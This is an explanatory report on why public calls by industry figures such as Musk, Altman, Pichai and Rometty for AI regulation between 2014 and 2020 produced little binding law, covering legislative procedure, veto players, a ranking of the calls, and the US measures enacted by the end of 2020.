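# Why early calls from industry figures for AI regulation produced so little law

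## How a call for regulation becomes law

Artificial intelligence (AI) regulation consists of the laws, agency rules and official guidance that governments use to control how people and companies build, sell and use AI systems. Between 2014 and 2020, some of the industry's best-known figures and companies publicly asked for more of it, including Microsoft, Amazon, Google, IBM, Elon Musk of Tesla and SpaceX, and Sam Altman of OpenAI. By the end of 2020, few binding rules had followed.

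An industry call is a public request for government regulation of AI by a founder, executive or company that builds, sells or funds it. The request has no legal force. Lawmakers or regulators have to turn it into a rule that an official can enforce, and such attempts often fail for reasons unrelated to AI, which helps explain why so little came of the calls.

### From a speech to an enforceable rule

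An issue has to compete with others for the attention of the public and politicians. Its share of that attention is called its salience, which can jump after a triggering event, a visible harm or scandal that moves the issue onto the legislative agenda. The Washington State Legislature's guide to its own procedure lists recent events and changes in technology among the usual sources of new bills.

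Someone then has to draft the law and define its regulatory object, meaning the product, activity or actor it covers, clearly enough for an official to tell who must comply. The call "Governments should regulate AI" doesn't define one. A lawyer could start drafting from a more specific proposal, such as "A company must test the error rate of its face-matching software before selling it to police."

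The draft also needs a committee, agency or level of government with jurisdiction, which is the legal authority to act on its subject. The bill will not be sent to a committee that lacks jurisdiction, and an agency that acts without it will lose if challenged in court.

Even a well-drafted bill in the right committee needs the consent of everyone who can stop it. Tsebelis (1995), in *Decision Making in Political Systems*, calls these people and bodies, such as a president or each chamber of a legislature, veto players. Tsebelis argues that change becomes less likely when there are more veto players, when their positions are further apart, and when each is more united internally. Andy Billig, a Washington state senator, told Spokane Public Radio that he had once counted 37 places where a bill could fail.

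If the bill survives and someone has the power and money to enforce it, the result is binding law, meaning a statute or agency rule that imposes legal duties. The alternative is soft law: guidance, principles, standards and voluntary commitments that no court enforces directly. Soft law avoids most of the obstacles above. For instance, a US agency can issue guidance without the public notice and comment that a binding rule normally requires, according to the Congressional Research Service's *An Overview of Federal Regulations and the Rulemaking Process*.

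### Four routes to binding law

A US federal statute starts as a bill, which only a member of Congress may introduce. The Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to the Legislative Process in the U.S. Congress* describes the stages. Attorneys in each chamber help members draft the text. The House sends the bill to every committee with jurisdiction over some part of it, while the Senate usually sends it only to the committee that handles its main subject. Committees receive far more bills than they can study, and the chair chooses which ones get a hearing or a vote.

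A bill that gets out of committee still needs floor time, which majority leaders largely control in the House. In the Senate, a minority can hold off a final vote unless three-fifths of senators, usually 60, agree to end debate. Both chambers must pass identical text. The president may veto the bill, and overriding the veto takes a two-thirds vote in each chamber. All of this has to happen within one two-year Congress.

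Most bills in Congress fail, many of them early in the process. The Washington Examiner's *Current Congress on track to end as least productive* counted nearly 19,000 bills in the Congress of 2023–24 and 137 public laws with two weeks left, a success rate below 1%. Bills that pass the House do much better. *Where Bills Die in the U.S. Senate* (Volden and Wiseman, 2024) followed the House-passed bills that reached the Senate in three Congresses between 2017 and 2023, more than 700 in each. Over half got no Senate action, but 28% of the bills became law on their own and another 7% to 12% became law inside larger packages, so more than a third became law.

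Over the same three Congresses, the number of Senate bills that moved past committee and had their text enacted in larger packages, such as the annual defence authorisation act, rose from 36 to 102. A count of AI laws that included only statutes with "artificial intelligence" in the title would miss AI provisions enacted this way.

An agency can issue a rule without a new vote in Congress, but only under authority Congress has already given it. The agency publishes a proposal that cites its legal authority, takes public comments (typically for at least 30 days) and then publishes a final rule with its responses. The White House's Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs reviews significant drafts before publication. Courts can strike the rule down if the agency exceeded its statutory authority, and Congress can overturn it or refuse to fund its enforcement. The limit on authority is often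 the hard part of regulating a new technology. An agency whose statute covers cars can write rules about the software in cars, but it will struggle to justify a rule about software in general.

Federal rulemaking is also slow. GAO's *Federal Rulemaking* (2009), from the office that audits federal agencies for Congress, traced 16 rules and found that they took about four years on average, ranging from about one year to nearly 14. GAO cautioned that its sample did not represent all agencies or all rules. Legal Planet's *The Slow Pace of Rulemaking* (2016) cites a shorter average from the advocacy group Public Citizen of about 2.5 years for an economically significant rule, counted from its first appearance on the government's regulatory agenda. The time rulemaking takes may therefore be enough to explain some of the gap after the industry's calls. An agency that began a rule in mid-2017 would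 have finished around the start of 2020 at Public Citizen's pace, and in mid-2021 at GAO's.

State procedure resembles federal procedure but allows less time. Washington State's legislature meets for 105 days in odd-numbered years and 60 in even-numbered ones, and a bill that misses a cut-off date for leaving committee or passing a chamber generally goes no further that session. A Rules Committee decides which bills reach the floor, and each member selects two or three to move forward. The governor can veto all or part of a bill.

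A bill's odds can be better in a state than in Congress, though they are still poor. In New York, Reinvent Albany's *One in Nine Bills Introduced by NYS Legislature Becomes Law* (2025) found that the governor signed 11% of the bills from the 2023–24 session. About half the bills had been introduced in only one chamber and so could not become law. Legislators also file bills to please donors and constituents or to get press coverage, so the raw failure rate exaggerates how hard it is to pass a bill whose sponsors are serious about it.

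Federal law can also displace a state law that conflicts with it, which lawyers call preemption. Adkins, Pepper and Sykes (2023), in *Federal Preemption*, distinguish express preemption, where the federal law explicitly displaces state law, from implied preemption, which courts may infer because federal rules already fill the whole field, because nobody could obey both laws at once, or because the state law obstructs a federal goal. Supporters of broad preemption want uniform national rules, and opponents want states to remain free to experiment. A company that sells in all fifty states may therefore ask for a federal law partly to escape state laws, and a federal statute can leave it with fewer duties than before.

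In the European Union, with few exceptions, only the European Commission, the EU's executive, can propose a law. Parliament, national governments meeting in the Council, or citizens through a formal initiative may ask for one. The Commission must explain its decision whether or not it acts, according to the Council of the EU's *The ordinary legislative procedure*. The directly elected Parliament and the Council then have up to three readings to agree on the same text, and they often bargain in informal three-way meetings with the Commission, known as trilogues. Parliament gives each proposal to one lead committee, which appoints a single member, the rapporteur, to draft Parliament's position and lead the proposal through negotiations, as the European Parliament's *The Ordinary Legislative Procedure* explains.

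The first reading in the EU has no deadline. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2024) found that in the 2019–2024 term, laws agreed at first reading took an average of 17 months and those agreed at second reading took 39. These averages cover only completed procedures, so they exclude proposals that stalled. But the EU has no counterpart to the thousands of bills that individual members of Congress file with no prospect of passage, because a proposal exists only once the Commission has decided to back it. Winning that support may be a reformer's hardest task.

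### Grading the outcomes

Governments can respond to a call for regulation with measures much weaker than a legal duty on companies. The table ranks the possible responses from strongest to weakest legal force.

| Grade | What the government does | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
| Duties on private companies | Requires or forbids something, with a penalty or a right to sue behind it | Binding law |
| Duties on government users | Limits how police, benefits offices or other public bodies buy or use AI | Binding law |
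| Funding or study | Pays for research, or sets up a commission to report | No duty on those who build or use AI |
| Guidance | Publishes principles, standards or advice | Soft law |
| Voluntary codes | Leaves companies to make and keep their own promises | Soft law |

A statute that only pays for research is formally a law, but it belongs in the middle row because it doesn't tell any developer or user what to do. A statute with many parts is graded by its strongest part. Duties on government users also reach companies indirectly, because suppliers have to meet them to win contracts. The ranking measures legal force, so a disclosure duty on one type of chatbot ranks above a set of principles for the whole industry, even if the principles change more of what companies do.

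### Four explanations and their predictions

One possible explanation for why the calls produced so little in the top two rows is that nobody could define AI clearly enough to write a workable rule for it. If so, narrow uses with clear boundaries should have been regulated well before AI in general. Another is that no committee or agency had authority over AI as a whole, so each could leave the problem to another. In that case, fields with one clear regulator should have been regulated first.

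The third explanation is low salience, meaning that too few voters and politicians cared enough about AI to spend scarce legislative time on it. If so, laws should follow visible harm and address the kind of harm people saw. The fourth is industry influence, which in its strongest form becomes regulatory capture, where an industry steers regulation away from the public interest and towards its own. If this explanation is right, bills that companies favour should pass and bills they oppose should fail, whatever executives say in speeches.

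Several of these explanations can be true at once, because a proposal has to clear every step. As an illustration, a proposal that faces four independent obstacles, with an even chance of getting past each, would become law about 6% of the time. Removing one obstacle would raise that only to 12.5%, so seven in eight proposals would still fail. The failure in committee of a bill with a perfectly clear definition is therefore weak evidence about whether definitions were a problem for other bills.

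The explanations also overlap. Immergut (1990), in *Institutions, Veto Points, and Policy Results*, compared the lobbying of doctors' associations in Switzerland, France and Sweden to explain why some governments could override them on health policy. She concluded that the profession had no general veto and drew its power from the points at which each political system allowed one. If AI companies resemble doctors in this respect, their influence depends partly on how many committees and chambers can block a bill, and a bill's failure can be evidence for both the second and fourth explanations.

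The predictions can overlap heavily, as they do for driverless cars. A car is a well-defined object, a national regulator already oversees vehicle safety, and a fatal crash is a highly visible harm. An early law on driverless cars would therefore fit three of the four explanations, and it would also fit the fourth if manufacturers had supported it.

Ganghof (2003), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Veto Player Analysis*, also lists the difficulty of establishing what veto players want among the main problems in this kind of research. Companies' preferences are no easier to establish. A firm may endorse a bill because it wants the rule, because it expects the bill to pass anyway and hopes to shape it, or because it prefers the bill to a stricter one. In each case, the firm will look influential if the bill passes, but it may have changed nothing.

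Counting wins and losses among filed bills could understate companies' influence, because the AI bill they would have fought hardest may never have found a sponsor. Tsebelis warns that a larger sample does not remove bias when the cases that exist differ from those that could have existed.

The most useful cases are those in which some of the obstacles were present and others were absent. If a narrow use of AI had a clear regulator and still no law passed, that weakens the first two explanations. A scandal that lawmakers ignored weakens the third. A bill that failed despite support from companies counts against the simplest version of the fourth, although another lobby may have had more influence.

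## What industry figures asked for between 2014 and 2020

The industry calls ranged from one sentence at a university event to a five-part plan for a new agency. None of the general calls included draft legal text, though Microsoft's and Amazon's narrower proposals on facial recognition came closer to legislation. How useful each call could have been to someone drafting a law depends on the harm the speaker named, what they wanted to regulate, the legal instrument they had in mind and the institution they expected to act.

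### The first calls, 2014 and 2015

In October 2014, Musk told an audience at MIT that AI was probably humanity's biggest existential threat. He was "increasingly inclined to think" there should be some regulatory oversight, perhaps national and international, to keep people from doing something very foolish, according to CBS News' *Elon Musk says artificial intelligence is like "summoning the demon"*. He did not say which products the oversight should cover, what duties it should impose or which agency should run it. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, a Cambridge research centre whose advisory board Musk had recently joined, published a longer quotation, but it gives no further detail about the oversight.

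Musk says he also raised the subject with President Barack Obama. *Elon Musk agrees A.I. will hit people 'like an asteroid'* (Mollman, 2023) reports a 2023 tweet in which Musk said he had used his only one-on-one meeting with Obama as president to encourage AI regulation, not to promote Tesla or SpaceX. Mollman adds that the two men had dinner in San Francisco in February 2015, which may be the meeting Musk meant. Musk had already said on Joe Rogan's podcast in 2018 that he had talked to Obama about AI and that Obama listened. Both accounts are Musk's own, and he doesn't say in either one what he wanted Obama to do.

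Altman published a much fuller proposal in March 2015. He was then president of Y Combinator, a firm that funds startups, and he co-founded OpenAI later that year. Altman, in *Machine intelligence, part 2*, wrote that the US government and all others should regulate the development of "superhuman machine intelligence", or SMI, which he thought was probably decades away. He worried about people misusing machine intelligence to attack financial markets or air traffic control, and about an SMI that behaved in ways its developers had not expected. He wanted regulation to do five things:

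1. **Observe progress.** Governments would look around the world for groups that were training a significant machine intelligence or already getting help from one. Companies working on SMI would periodically show regulators what their systems could do, without having to disclose their methods.
2. **Require safeguards during development.** Past a certain checkpoint, developers might have to work only on computers with no network connection, have a person approve each round of a program's self-improvement, and submit parts of their code to outside review.
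3. **Put rules into the first SMI.** It must not harm humanity directly or indirectly. It should detect other SMI under development but do nothing about it, and should otherwise have no effect on the world.
4. **Fund research.** Groups that complied would get plenty of money for research and development, especially for safety research.
5. **Plan for the long term.** Governments would provide a framework for working out how people could live safely and happily alongside SMI. Altman thought this could wait.

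The first three items would have placed duties on developers, so enacting them would have required binding law. The fourth is a request for funding, and the fifth is closer to a request for a study.

Altman thought regulating AI would need a new agency because the US had "broken all trust with the tech community" over the previous couple of years. He didn't explain the remark, but he was probably referring to the government surveillance that Edward Snowden disclosed in 2013. He expected the rules to work partly by limiting financing, since most venture capital firms and large technology companies would not want to break a major law.

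Altman also conceded that his plan was "not nearly specific enough", and said he meant it to start a conversation. The post has no test for when a developer reaches the "checkpoint" that triggers the safeguards. The third requirement was even less usable, because no SMI existed and Altman admitted that nobody knew how to build such rules into one. He also had doubts about the second, and expected safeguards to catch accidental errors at best.

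The duty to show regulators current capabilities was more practical. Congress could have required companies above some size to demonstrate their most advanced systems to an agency every six months, without first defining "superhuman". Altman didn't propose such a trigger, but a drafter could have added one.

### Weapons and robots

Some industry figures asked for rules on one use of AI. In July 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, published an open letter asking for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons "beyond meaningful human control". Its signers included Musk, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and many AI researchers. They feared an arms race in cheap weapons that select and attack targets without human intervention.

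In the letter's examples, the ban would cover an armed quadcopter that searches for people matching a description, but not a remotely piloted drone if humans made all its targeting decisions. The ban would still have had to define "meaningful" control, but autonomous weapons were far better suited to regulation than AI in general.

In August 2017, 116 founders of robotics and AI companies, including Musk, wrote to the members of the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular weapons. They asked the members to prevent an arms race and protect civilians, but did not say how. The members had already set up a group of experts on autonomous weapons, but its first meeting had just been cancelled because some countries had not paid their dues. Even a clear subject and an existing forum did not guarantee quick work. Like the earlier letter, this one asked for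 limits that would fall mainly on armies and arms makers, and would have had little effect on most of the signers' own businesses.

In a February 2017 interview with the news site Quartz, Bill Gates, Microsoft's co-founder and then a member of its board, proposed taxing robots that take people's jobs. A factory worker who earns $50,000 pays tax on that income, he said, and a robot doing the same work should be taxed at a similar level. The money could pay for work that still needs people, such as caring for the elderly. Legislatures already have jurisdiction over taxes, so the proposal needed no new agency, but a law would have had to define a robot. Software that lets four accountants do the work of five also replaces a worker, and Gates didn't say whether he would tax it.

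### Musk and the governors, July 2017

Musk made his best-known call for AI regulation on 15 July 2017, at the summer meeting of the National Governors Association (NGA) in Providence, Rhode Island. More than 30 governors attended, according to the NGA's *NGA Summer Meeting Highlights Innovation, International Collaboration* (2017), although Musk later remembered speaking to all 50. Nevada's governor, Brian Sandoval, interviewed him on stage, and AI took up only a small part of the hour (Morris, *Elon Musk Says Artificial Intelligence Is the 'Greatest Risk We Face'*, 2017).

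Early in the session, Musk warned the governors about regulation in general. In the Singju Post's transcript, he calls regulations "immortal" and urges governors to review old rules periodically. He turned to AI when Sandoval asked whether robots would take everybody's jobs. Musk said AI was a rare case in which governments should regulate before the harm arrived, because waiting for the usual disasters and public outcry would take too long. He described AI as a risk to civilisation as a whole, unlike car crashes, faulty drugs or bad food, and pointed out that few people would want to abolish the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and trust aircraft makers not to cut corners.

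John Hickenlooper, the Democratic governor of Colorado, asked what leaders should do about a subject with "such a large landscape". Musk replied that the first task was to learn as much as possible about the technology and its progress, but he did not propose a rule for governors to adopt. He talked about AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that had beaten the world's best players at the board game Go, and about how an AI might start a war. He suggested that it could hack an airline's routing system to send a passenger plane over a war zone, then tell the forces below that an enemy aircraft was overhead.

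Doug Ducey, the Republican governor of Arizona, then said he was surprised that Musk wanted regulations "before we know exactly what we're dealing with". He argued that if someone told the public about a colourless, odourless, explosive gas, people would demand a ban, and then nobody would have natural gas. He said he still did not understand what type of regulation Musk wanted "beyond slow down".

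Musk said the first step was "to gain insight", which the government did not yet have. He said a standard regulatory agency should find out what AI developers were doing and then make rules to protect the public. He expected most AI companies, though not his own, to complain that regulation would stifle innovation or drive the work to China.

This partly answered Ducey, since an agency that starts by studying AI does not have to know the right rules in advance. But Musk left out what a legislature would need to create one. He didn't say which companies the agency would cover, whether they would have to give it information, or whether the states or the federal government should set it up, though he was speaking to state governors.

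The Associated Press reported that Musk made a much more specific request the same day, when he met some governors privately and asked for relief from state laws that stop carmakers from selling directly to customers. Tesla had requested the meeting with Louisiana's governor, John Bel Edwards, who had recently signed a law that the company said blocked its sales there. Edwards told Musk to come to Louisiana and work out a compromise with the state's car dealers. Musk also discussed direct sales in private meetings with the governors of Rhode Island and Connecticut.

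The dealership request involved an existing law, a clear activity, a government with jurisdiction and a known opponent to bargain with, all of which the AI request lacked. The contrast shows that Musk knew how to ask a governor for something specific, but it doesn't show that he was insincere about AI. Tesla had dealt with dealership laws for years and lost sales because of them, whereas nobody had yet written a general AI law to amend.

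Hickenlooper told NPR a few days later that he had thought about Musk's warning more than anything else at the meeting, according to KPBS's *Musk's Warning Sparks Call For Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2017). He suggested that a bipartisan group of governors could work through possible solutions. He also favored starting early, because once an industry is established, a new rule takes something away from people who already have it.

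The session seems to have left little impression on most of the other governors. According to an unofficial, adapted copy of NBC News' *Elon Musk's first foray into high-level politics looked very different* (2025), reporters contacted nearly 20 of the governors who had attended, and only Terry McAuliffe of Virginia replied with a detailed recollection. This is weak evidence about what the governors thought in 2017, because the reporters asked them eight years later.

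### The argument from competition

Musk also argued to the governors that AI companies could not solve the problem themselves. Companies have to race to build AI, he said, because a competitor that gets there first will crush them. If one company slows down to check that its system is safe, its shareholders will ask why it is falling behind. A regulator could tell "all the teams in the game" to pause, and let each continue once the regulator was satisfied that it was safe.

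The reasoning describes a prisoner's dilemma. Two companies may both prefer a careful pace to a reckless race, but either one would lose its market by slowing down alone and could win by speeding up if the other slowed down. Each does better by racing whatever the other does, so both race and get a result neither wanted. A promise to slow down doesn't help much, because each company gains by breaking it. A penalty for racing can change the choice if it exceeds what the company would gain.

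If Musk was right about the race, soft law such as voluntary principles would not be enough, because companies would still have an incentive to race. A binding rule can remove that incentive for every company at once. An executive can therefore sincerely ask for regulation while running one of the companies in the race.

To enforce the rule, however, a regulator would have to decide what "safe" means, test for it and have the power to delay a company that failed. That is advance approval, which is much stronger than the fact-finding Musk suggested as a first step. The rule would also have to cover every serious competitor. A state could regulate products sold within its borders, but it would struggle to control the pace of research elsewhere, and even a federal law might leave foreign developers free to carry on.

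Musk addressed only part of this last problem. He told Ducey that Boeing had not moved to China to escape US aviation rules, and that AI companies would not move either unless the rules were overbearing. But a Chinese competitor would not need to move to escape US rules. Altman had answered that objection in 2015 by arguing that a little regulation was unlikely to overcome the American lead in talent and experience. His argument holds only if the rules are light and only while the lead lasts.

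A company that trails its rivals might also welcome a pause that applied to everyone, because it would have time to catch up. Musk had helped to found OpenAI in 2015, and he wrote in 2023 that he had wanted it to be a counterweight to Google. He therefore had a competitive interest in the pace of Google's research. He also said he feared the technology, and his public remarks can't show how much each motive contributed to his calls for regulation.

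### From an agency to a committee

On a Tesla earnings call in August 2017, Musk distinguished insight from oversight and said that government should first understand what was going on in AI and then choose rules. He was not asking anyone to stop developing it (Korosec, 2017, *Elon Musk Thinks Governments Should Study Artificial Intelligence*). About a week later, just after North Korea had threatened a missile strike on Guam, he said that AI was a far greater risk than North Korea and that governments should regulate it like anything else that could endanger the public (Segarra, 2017, *Elon Musk*).

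By September 2018, Elon Musk sounded resigned. He told Joe Rogan that he had tried for years to persuade people to slow AI down and regulate it, but nobody had listened, according to The Singju Post's transcript of the podcast. He said the obvious step was a government committee that would first gain insight and then perhaps propose rules. In an interview with the journalist Kara Swisher, he suggested that the committee spend a year or two learning and then write rules in consultation with industry.

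Musk told the governors that they needed to get on with it "pronto", but a government could have followed his advice exactly and still imposed no duty on any company for years. If Congress had set up the kind of committee he proposed at the end of 2018 and given it two years, rule-writing would have started around the end of 2020.

On another episode of Rogan's podcast, quoted in Corporate Crime Reporter's *Elon Musk Talks Auto Safety and Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, Musk said the agency should resemble the FAA or the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Rogan doubted that a government agency could do the job. Musk replied that industry could capture a government regulator, but was more likely to capture a body it ran itself. He has since moved towards the industry-run oversight he warned about. Fortune's *Musk says frontier AI models should face peer review from rival labs* reports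 that he prefers that competing developers review a model before its release, with government as a last resort.

The FAA and FDA are more demanding models than the word "oversight" suggests. The FAA certifies aircraft designs and the FDA approves new drugs before companies can sell them. Both agencies also review a recognisable product. Musk did not say what the equivalent product would be for AI, where a company may use a system internally or change it every week.

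In February 2020, Elon Musk tweeted that all organisations developing advanced AI should be regulated, "including Tesla", and that both national governments and global bodies should regulate them, according to Digital Trends (2020). He did at least say who should be regulated, though he didn't define "advanced".

### Google and IBM in January 2020

By 2020, large companies were also making general calls for regulation, but said much less about human extinction. Sundar Pichai, chief executive of Google and its parent company Alphabet, wrote in the *Financial Times* that January that AI needed regulation and that the only question was how to approach it. His examples of harm included deepfakes (realistic fake images, audio or video) and abuses of facial recognition.

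Pichai wanted governments to build on existing law where they could. He suggested Europe's data protection regulation as a foundation and thought existing rules for medical devices could cover AI products in that field, while self-driving cars would need new rules. He asked regulators to weigh potential harms against benefits and to coordinate internationally. This approach avoids defining AI as a whole, leaves much of the work to agencies that already have jurisdiction, and adds few new duties. Legislators who agreed with him would still have had to decide which uses existing law failed to cover.

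IBM's chief executive, Ginni Rometty, introduced "precision regulation" at the World Economic Forum in Davos the same month and announced a new policy research lab, as CIO Dive reported. Precision regulation meant regulating particular uses of AI according to their risk, rather than the underlying technology. Under IBM's published proposal, companies would appoint an official responsible for trustworthy AI, tell people when they were dealing with an AI system, explain its decisions and test it for bias, with stricter requirements for riskier uses.

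An inspector could check some of the duties IBM proposed, such as whether a company has a responsible official and whether it tells job applicants that software is screening them. But IBM left governments to decide which uses were risky, how much bias was too much and what penalty to impose. The duties were also fairly easy for a large company to meet, since appointing an official and documenting its tests would cost it less, relative to its size, than they would cost a startup.

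Philip Nichols, a professor at the Wharton business school, suggested to CIO Dive that technology leaders might prefer early regulation to the overregulation that could follow after something went wrong. If so, a company could sincerely want a law and also want it to be mild. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, warned at Davos against waiting for AI to mature before regulating it, yet he opposed a facial recognition ban that the EU was considering.

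### Those who thought it was too early

Other parts of the industry gave government the opposite advice. Brian Krzanich, the chief executive of the chipmaker Intel, said in November 2017 that AI was in its infancy and that it was too early to regulate it. Intel sold processors to AI developers, so it had an interest in their growth. His point was still reasonable, and close to Ducey's. A rule written for the systems of 2017 might fit later ones badly.

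Other critics disputed the danger itself. Yann LeCun, then head of AI research at Facebook, told NPR that a desire to dominate is not correlated with intelligence, and that people who feared robot takeovers were projecting human traits onto machines. Facebook's founder, Mark Zuckerberg, also criticised Musk's warnings, and Musk replied that Zuckerberg's understanding of the subject was "limited". *Arizona Governor Doug Ducey questions Musk over creation of new rules statement*, Higgins's account of the governors' meeting, says that proponents of AI considered such concerns premature given the state of the technology.

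These objections apply mainly to Musk's and Altman's calls. Someone could agree with LeCun about robot takeovers and still support IBM's bias tests, since hiring software can be biased without any drive to dominate people. But the prominent argument in 2017 was about extinction, and leading figures in the industry disagreed about whether that threat was real, so legislators who preferred to wait could cite experts in support.

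### The calls ranked by specificity

The table ranks the calls by how much they left for the drafters of a law to decide, from least to most. The order is a judgement, and Altman's post and the 2015 weapons letter were the hardest to separate. Altman listed far more duties, but the letter described something an official could recognise. Musk's own calls take the last four places because he named the largest harm but gave the least detail about the rule he wanted. IBM named smaller harms and listed duties that a company could already have carried out.

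| Rank | Call | Harm named | Thing to regulate | Instrument | Who should act |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | IBM, January 2020 | Bias, unexplained decisions | Uses of AI, sorted by risk | Responsible official, disclosure, explanation, bias tests | Governments |
| 2 | Weapons letter, 2015 | Arms race | Offensive weapons beyond meaningful human control | Ban | Not specified |
| 3 | Altman, March 2015 | Misuse and accidents, up to human extinction | Development of SMI | Monitoring, safeguards, built-in rules, funding, long-term plan | A new US agency, and other governments |
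| 4 | Gates, February 2017 | Lost jobs and tax revenue | Robots that replace workers | Tax similar to a worker's | Governments |
| 5 | Weapons letter, 2017 | Arms race, harm to civilians | Lethal autonomous weapons | Left open | Members of a UN weapons treaty |
| 6 | Pichai, January 2020 | Deepfakes, abuse of facial recognition | Uses of AI, by sector | Existing law, with new rules where needed | Governments, in coordination |
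| 7 | Musk, 2017–18 | End of civilisation, war, job losses | AI development | Study by an agency or committee, then rules | Government, level unclear |
| 8 | Musk, February 2020 | None in the tweets | Organisations developing advanced AI | "Regulated" | National and global bodies |
| 9 | Musk at MIT, October 2014 | Existential threat | AI | "Some regulatory oversight" | Perhaps national and international bodies |
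| 10 | Musk to Obama, probably 2015 | Not reported | AI | Not reported | The president |

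## What governments enacted and issued by the end of 2020

By the end of 2020, Congress had passed no law requiring AI developers to address the dangers Musk and Altman had described. It had funded research, ordered studies and told federal agencies to plan their own use of AI. Most of the binding AI rules for private parties came from states and covered narrow uses such as chatbots, video job interviews and faked videos. Few of these measures seem to have resulted from industry calls for regulation, and several came before the calls they resemble.

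### The White House under Obama and Trump

The Obama administration published its main survey of AI policy, the National Science and Technology Council's *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, in October 2016, nine months before Musk spoke to the governors. The White House had co-hosted five public workshops and received 161 responses to a request for information. According to the report, commenters generally agreed that broad regulation of AI research or practice would be "inadvisable at this time". They wanted agencies to adapt existing rules, for instance by updating vehicle safety standards for driverless cars.

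The council also recommended a mild version of what Musk and Altman wanted. A federal subcommittee would track AI's progress towards milestones and report to senior officials, and industry would keep the government informed, including about milestones it expected to reach soon. One suggested milestone was a robot that could do all routine housecleaning as well as a person. The federal government therefore already had a body assigned to gather insight into AI when Musk told the governors that government needed this first. But companies had no duty to tell that body anything, and the council warned that competition could make commercial labs more secretive.

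Musk says he urged Obama to regulate AI, but the council said its work built on three earlier White House reports about big data. In its covering letter, the council also said machines were very unlikely to match people's general intelligence within 20 years, which gave officials little reason to demand more from companies.

Donald Trump's main AI order, *Maintaining American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2019), dealt mostly with research, data and worker training. It created no rights that anyone could enforce in court against the government. One section gave the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees agencies' spending and rules, 180 days to send the agencies guidance on regulating AI. OMB released a draft in January 2020 and the final memorandum on 17 November 2020, about 15 months late.

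The Office of Management and Budget's *Guidance for Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Applications* (2020) required agencies to avoid actions that "needlessly hamper AI innovation and growth". Before writing a rule, an agency was supposed to identify the problem, check whether existing law dealt with it, and compare the risks of the AI system with those of whatever it would replace. If a new rule wasn't worth its cost, the agency could do nothing or use guidance, pilot programmes or voluntary standards.

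The memo allowed narrow rules based on evidence of specific risks, with more scrutiny for riskier uses. This resembled IBM's "precision regulation", but IBM's public call can't have prompted it, because OMB released its draft before Rometty spoke at Davos. Musk had wanted nearly the opposite. He had argued that AI was a rare case where regulation should come before the harm, while OMB told agencies to avoid a "precautionary approach" that held AI to an impossibly high standard. OMB focused on "narrow" AI, meaning systems for specialised tasks, so it largely left out the superhuman machine intelligence that concerned Altman.

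Adam Thierer, then of the Mercatus Center, a research centre that favours light regulation, finds the same approach in both administrations. He traces it to the internet policy of the 1990s, when the Clinton administration decided that the private sector should lead and government should encourage self-regulation. If he is right, self-regulation was the federal government's default long before anyone called for AI regulation.

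OMB also asked agencies to report, by May 2021, their powers over AI and any AI rules they were planning. The Department of Energy's *M-21-06* (2021), dated that August, reports only that the department had "no information in response". Other agencies had more to regulate, so this reply is only weak evidence of how much activity OMB's memo produced.

### What Congress passed and what it left in committee

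The bill closest to Musk's request was the FUTURE of Artificial Intelligence Act of 2017, which members of both parties introduced five months after his speech. It would have created a committee of 19 voting members to advise the Secretary of Commerce: five from academia or research, six from industry, six from civil society and two from labour groups. The committee would have had 540 days to report, and the Secretary another 90 to send recommendations to Congress. Even if Congress had passed the bill on the day it was introduced, those recommendations would not have been due until September 2019.

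The bill covered artificial general intelligence, meaning a system at least as capable as a person across a wide range of behaviour. But its list of study topics began with how to encourage investment and did not mention catastrophic risk. The Office of Senator Todd Young (2017), an Indiana Republican and one of the bill's sponsors, described the aim as an "enabling environment" for AI development. The timing and the committee fit Musk's advice, but the sponsors' stated purpose doesn't, and there is no clear evidence that he inspired the bill. The House sent it to six committees, and ProPublica's bill tracker lists no major action after May 2018. The Senate version died in the Commerce Committee.

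The *Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2019* would have gone much further. It would have required the Federal Trade Commission, the main federal consumer protection agency, to write rules for automated decision systems, meaning software that makes or supports decisions about people. Large companies would have had to assess their systems for inaccuracy, bias and threats to privacy, then correct the problems they found. They could have kept the assessments secret, as the law firm Jones Day pointed out in *Proposed Algorithmic Accountability Act Targets Bias in Artificial Intelligence* (2019).

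When the Democratic senator Ron Wyden introduced the Algorithmic Accountability Act, he credited journalists, telling the Senate that "a flood of news reports and investigations" had brought biased algorithms to light (Wyden 2019). *A look at the proposed Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2019*, from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, names European and Californian privacy law as influences. Neither account mentions an executive's call for regulation.

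The Senate bill had two Democratic sponsors and died in a Republican-controlled committee. The House version had 32 sponsors, all Democrats. It died in a subcommittee even though Democrats controlled the House, so Republican opposition does not fully explain the failure. Even quick passage would have changed little by the end of 2020, because at the 2.5-year average for major federal rules, the FTC would have finished its work in late 2021.

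The AI laws that Congress passed required little of companies. The *AI in Government Act of 2020* set up a centre to help federal agencies adopt AI and, according to *Senate Report 116-225*, to make government more efficient. The act also required the Office of Management and Budget to issue guidance on agencies' use of AI, including how to find and reduce discriminatory effects. Each agency then had to publish either a plan for following the guidance or a statement that it neither used AI nor expected to. The act placed no duties on the companies that sold to agencies, and it did not ban any use of AI.

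The Center for Data Innovation notes that a first version of the bill failed in 2018. The House took up a new version in September 2020 under suspension of the rules, according to the *Congressional Record*. This procedure limits debate and requires a two-thirds vote, so leaders normally use it for uncontroversial bills. Congress enacted the text that December as part of a large spending law.

The *National AI Initiative Act* was larger and dealt mostly with funding. It authorised about $4.8 billion over five years for AI work at the National Science Foundation and about $390 million for the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), although Congress still had to appropriate the money. It also required NIST to develop a voluntary framework for managing AI risks. Congress passed the act in December 2020 as part of the annual defence bill. Trump vetoed the bill for reasons unrelated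 to AI, and Congress overrode the veto on 1 January 2021, one day after the period this section covers.

The act also created a national advisory committee, whose subjects included progress towards artificial general intelligence and the oversight of AI through "regulatory and nonregulatory approaches". It was quite similar to the committee Musk had described in 2018, except that it could not write rules.

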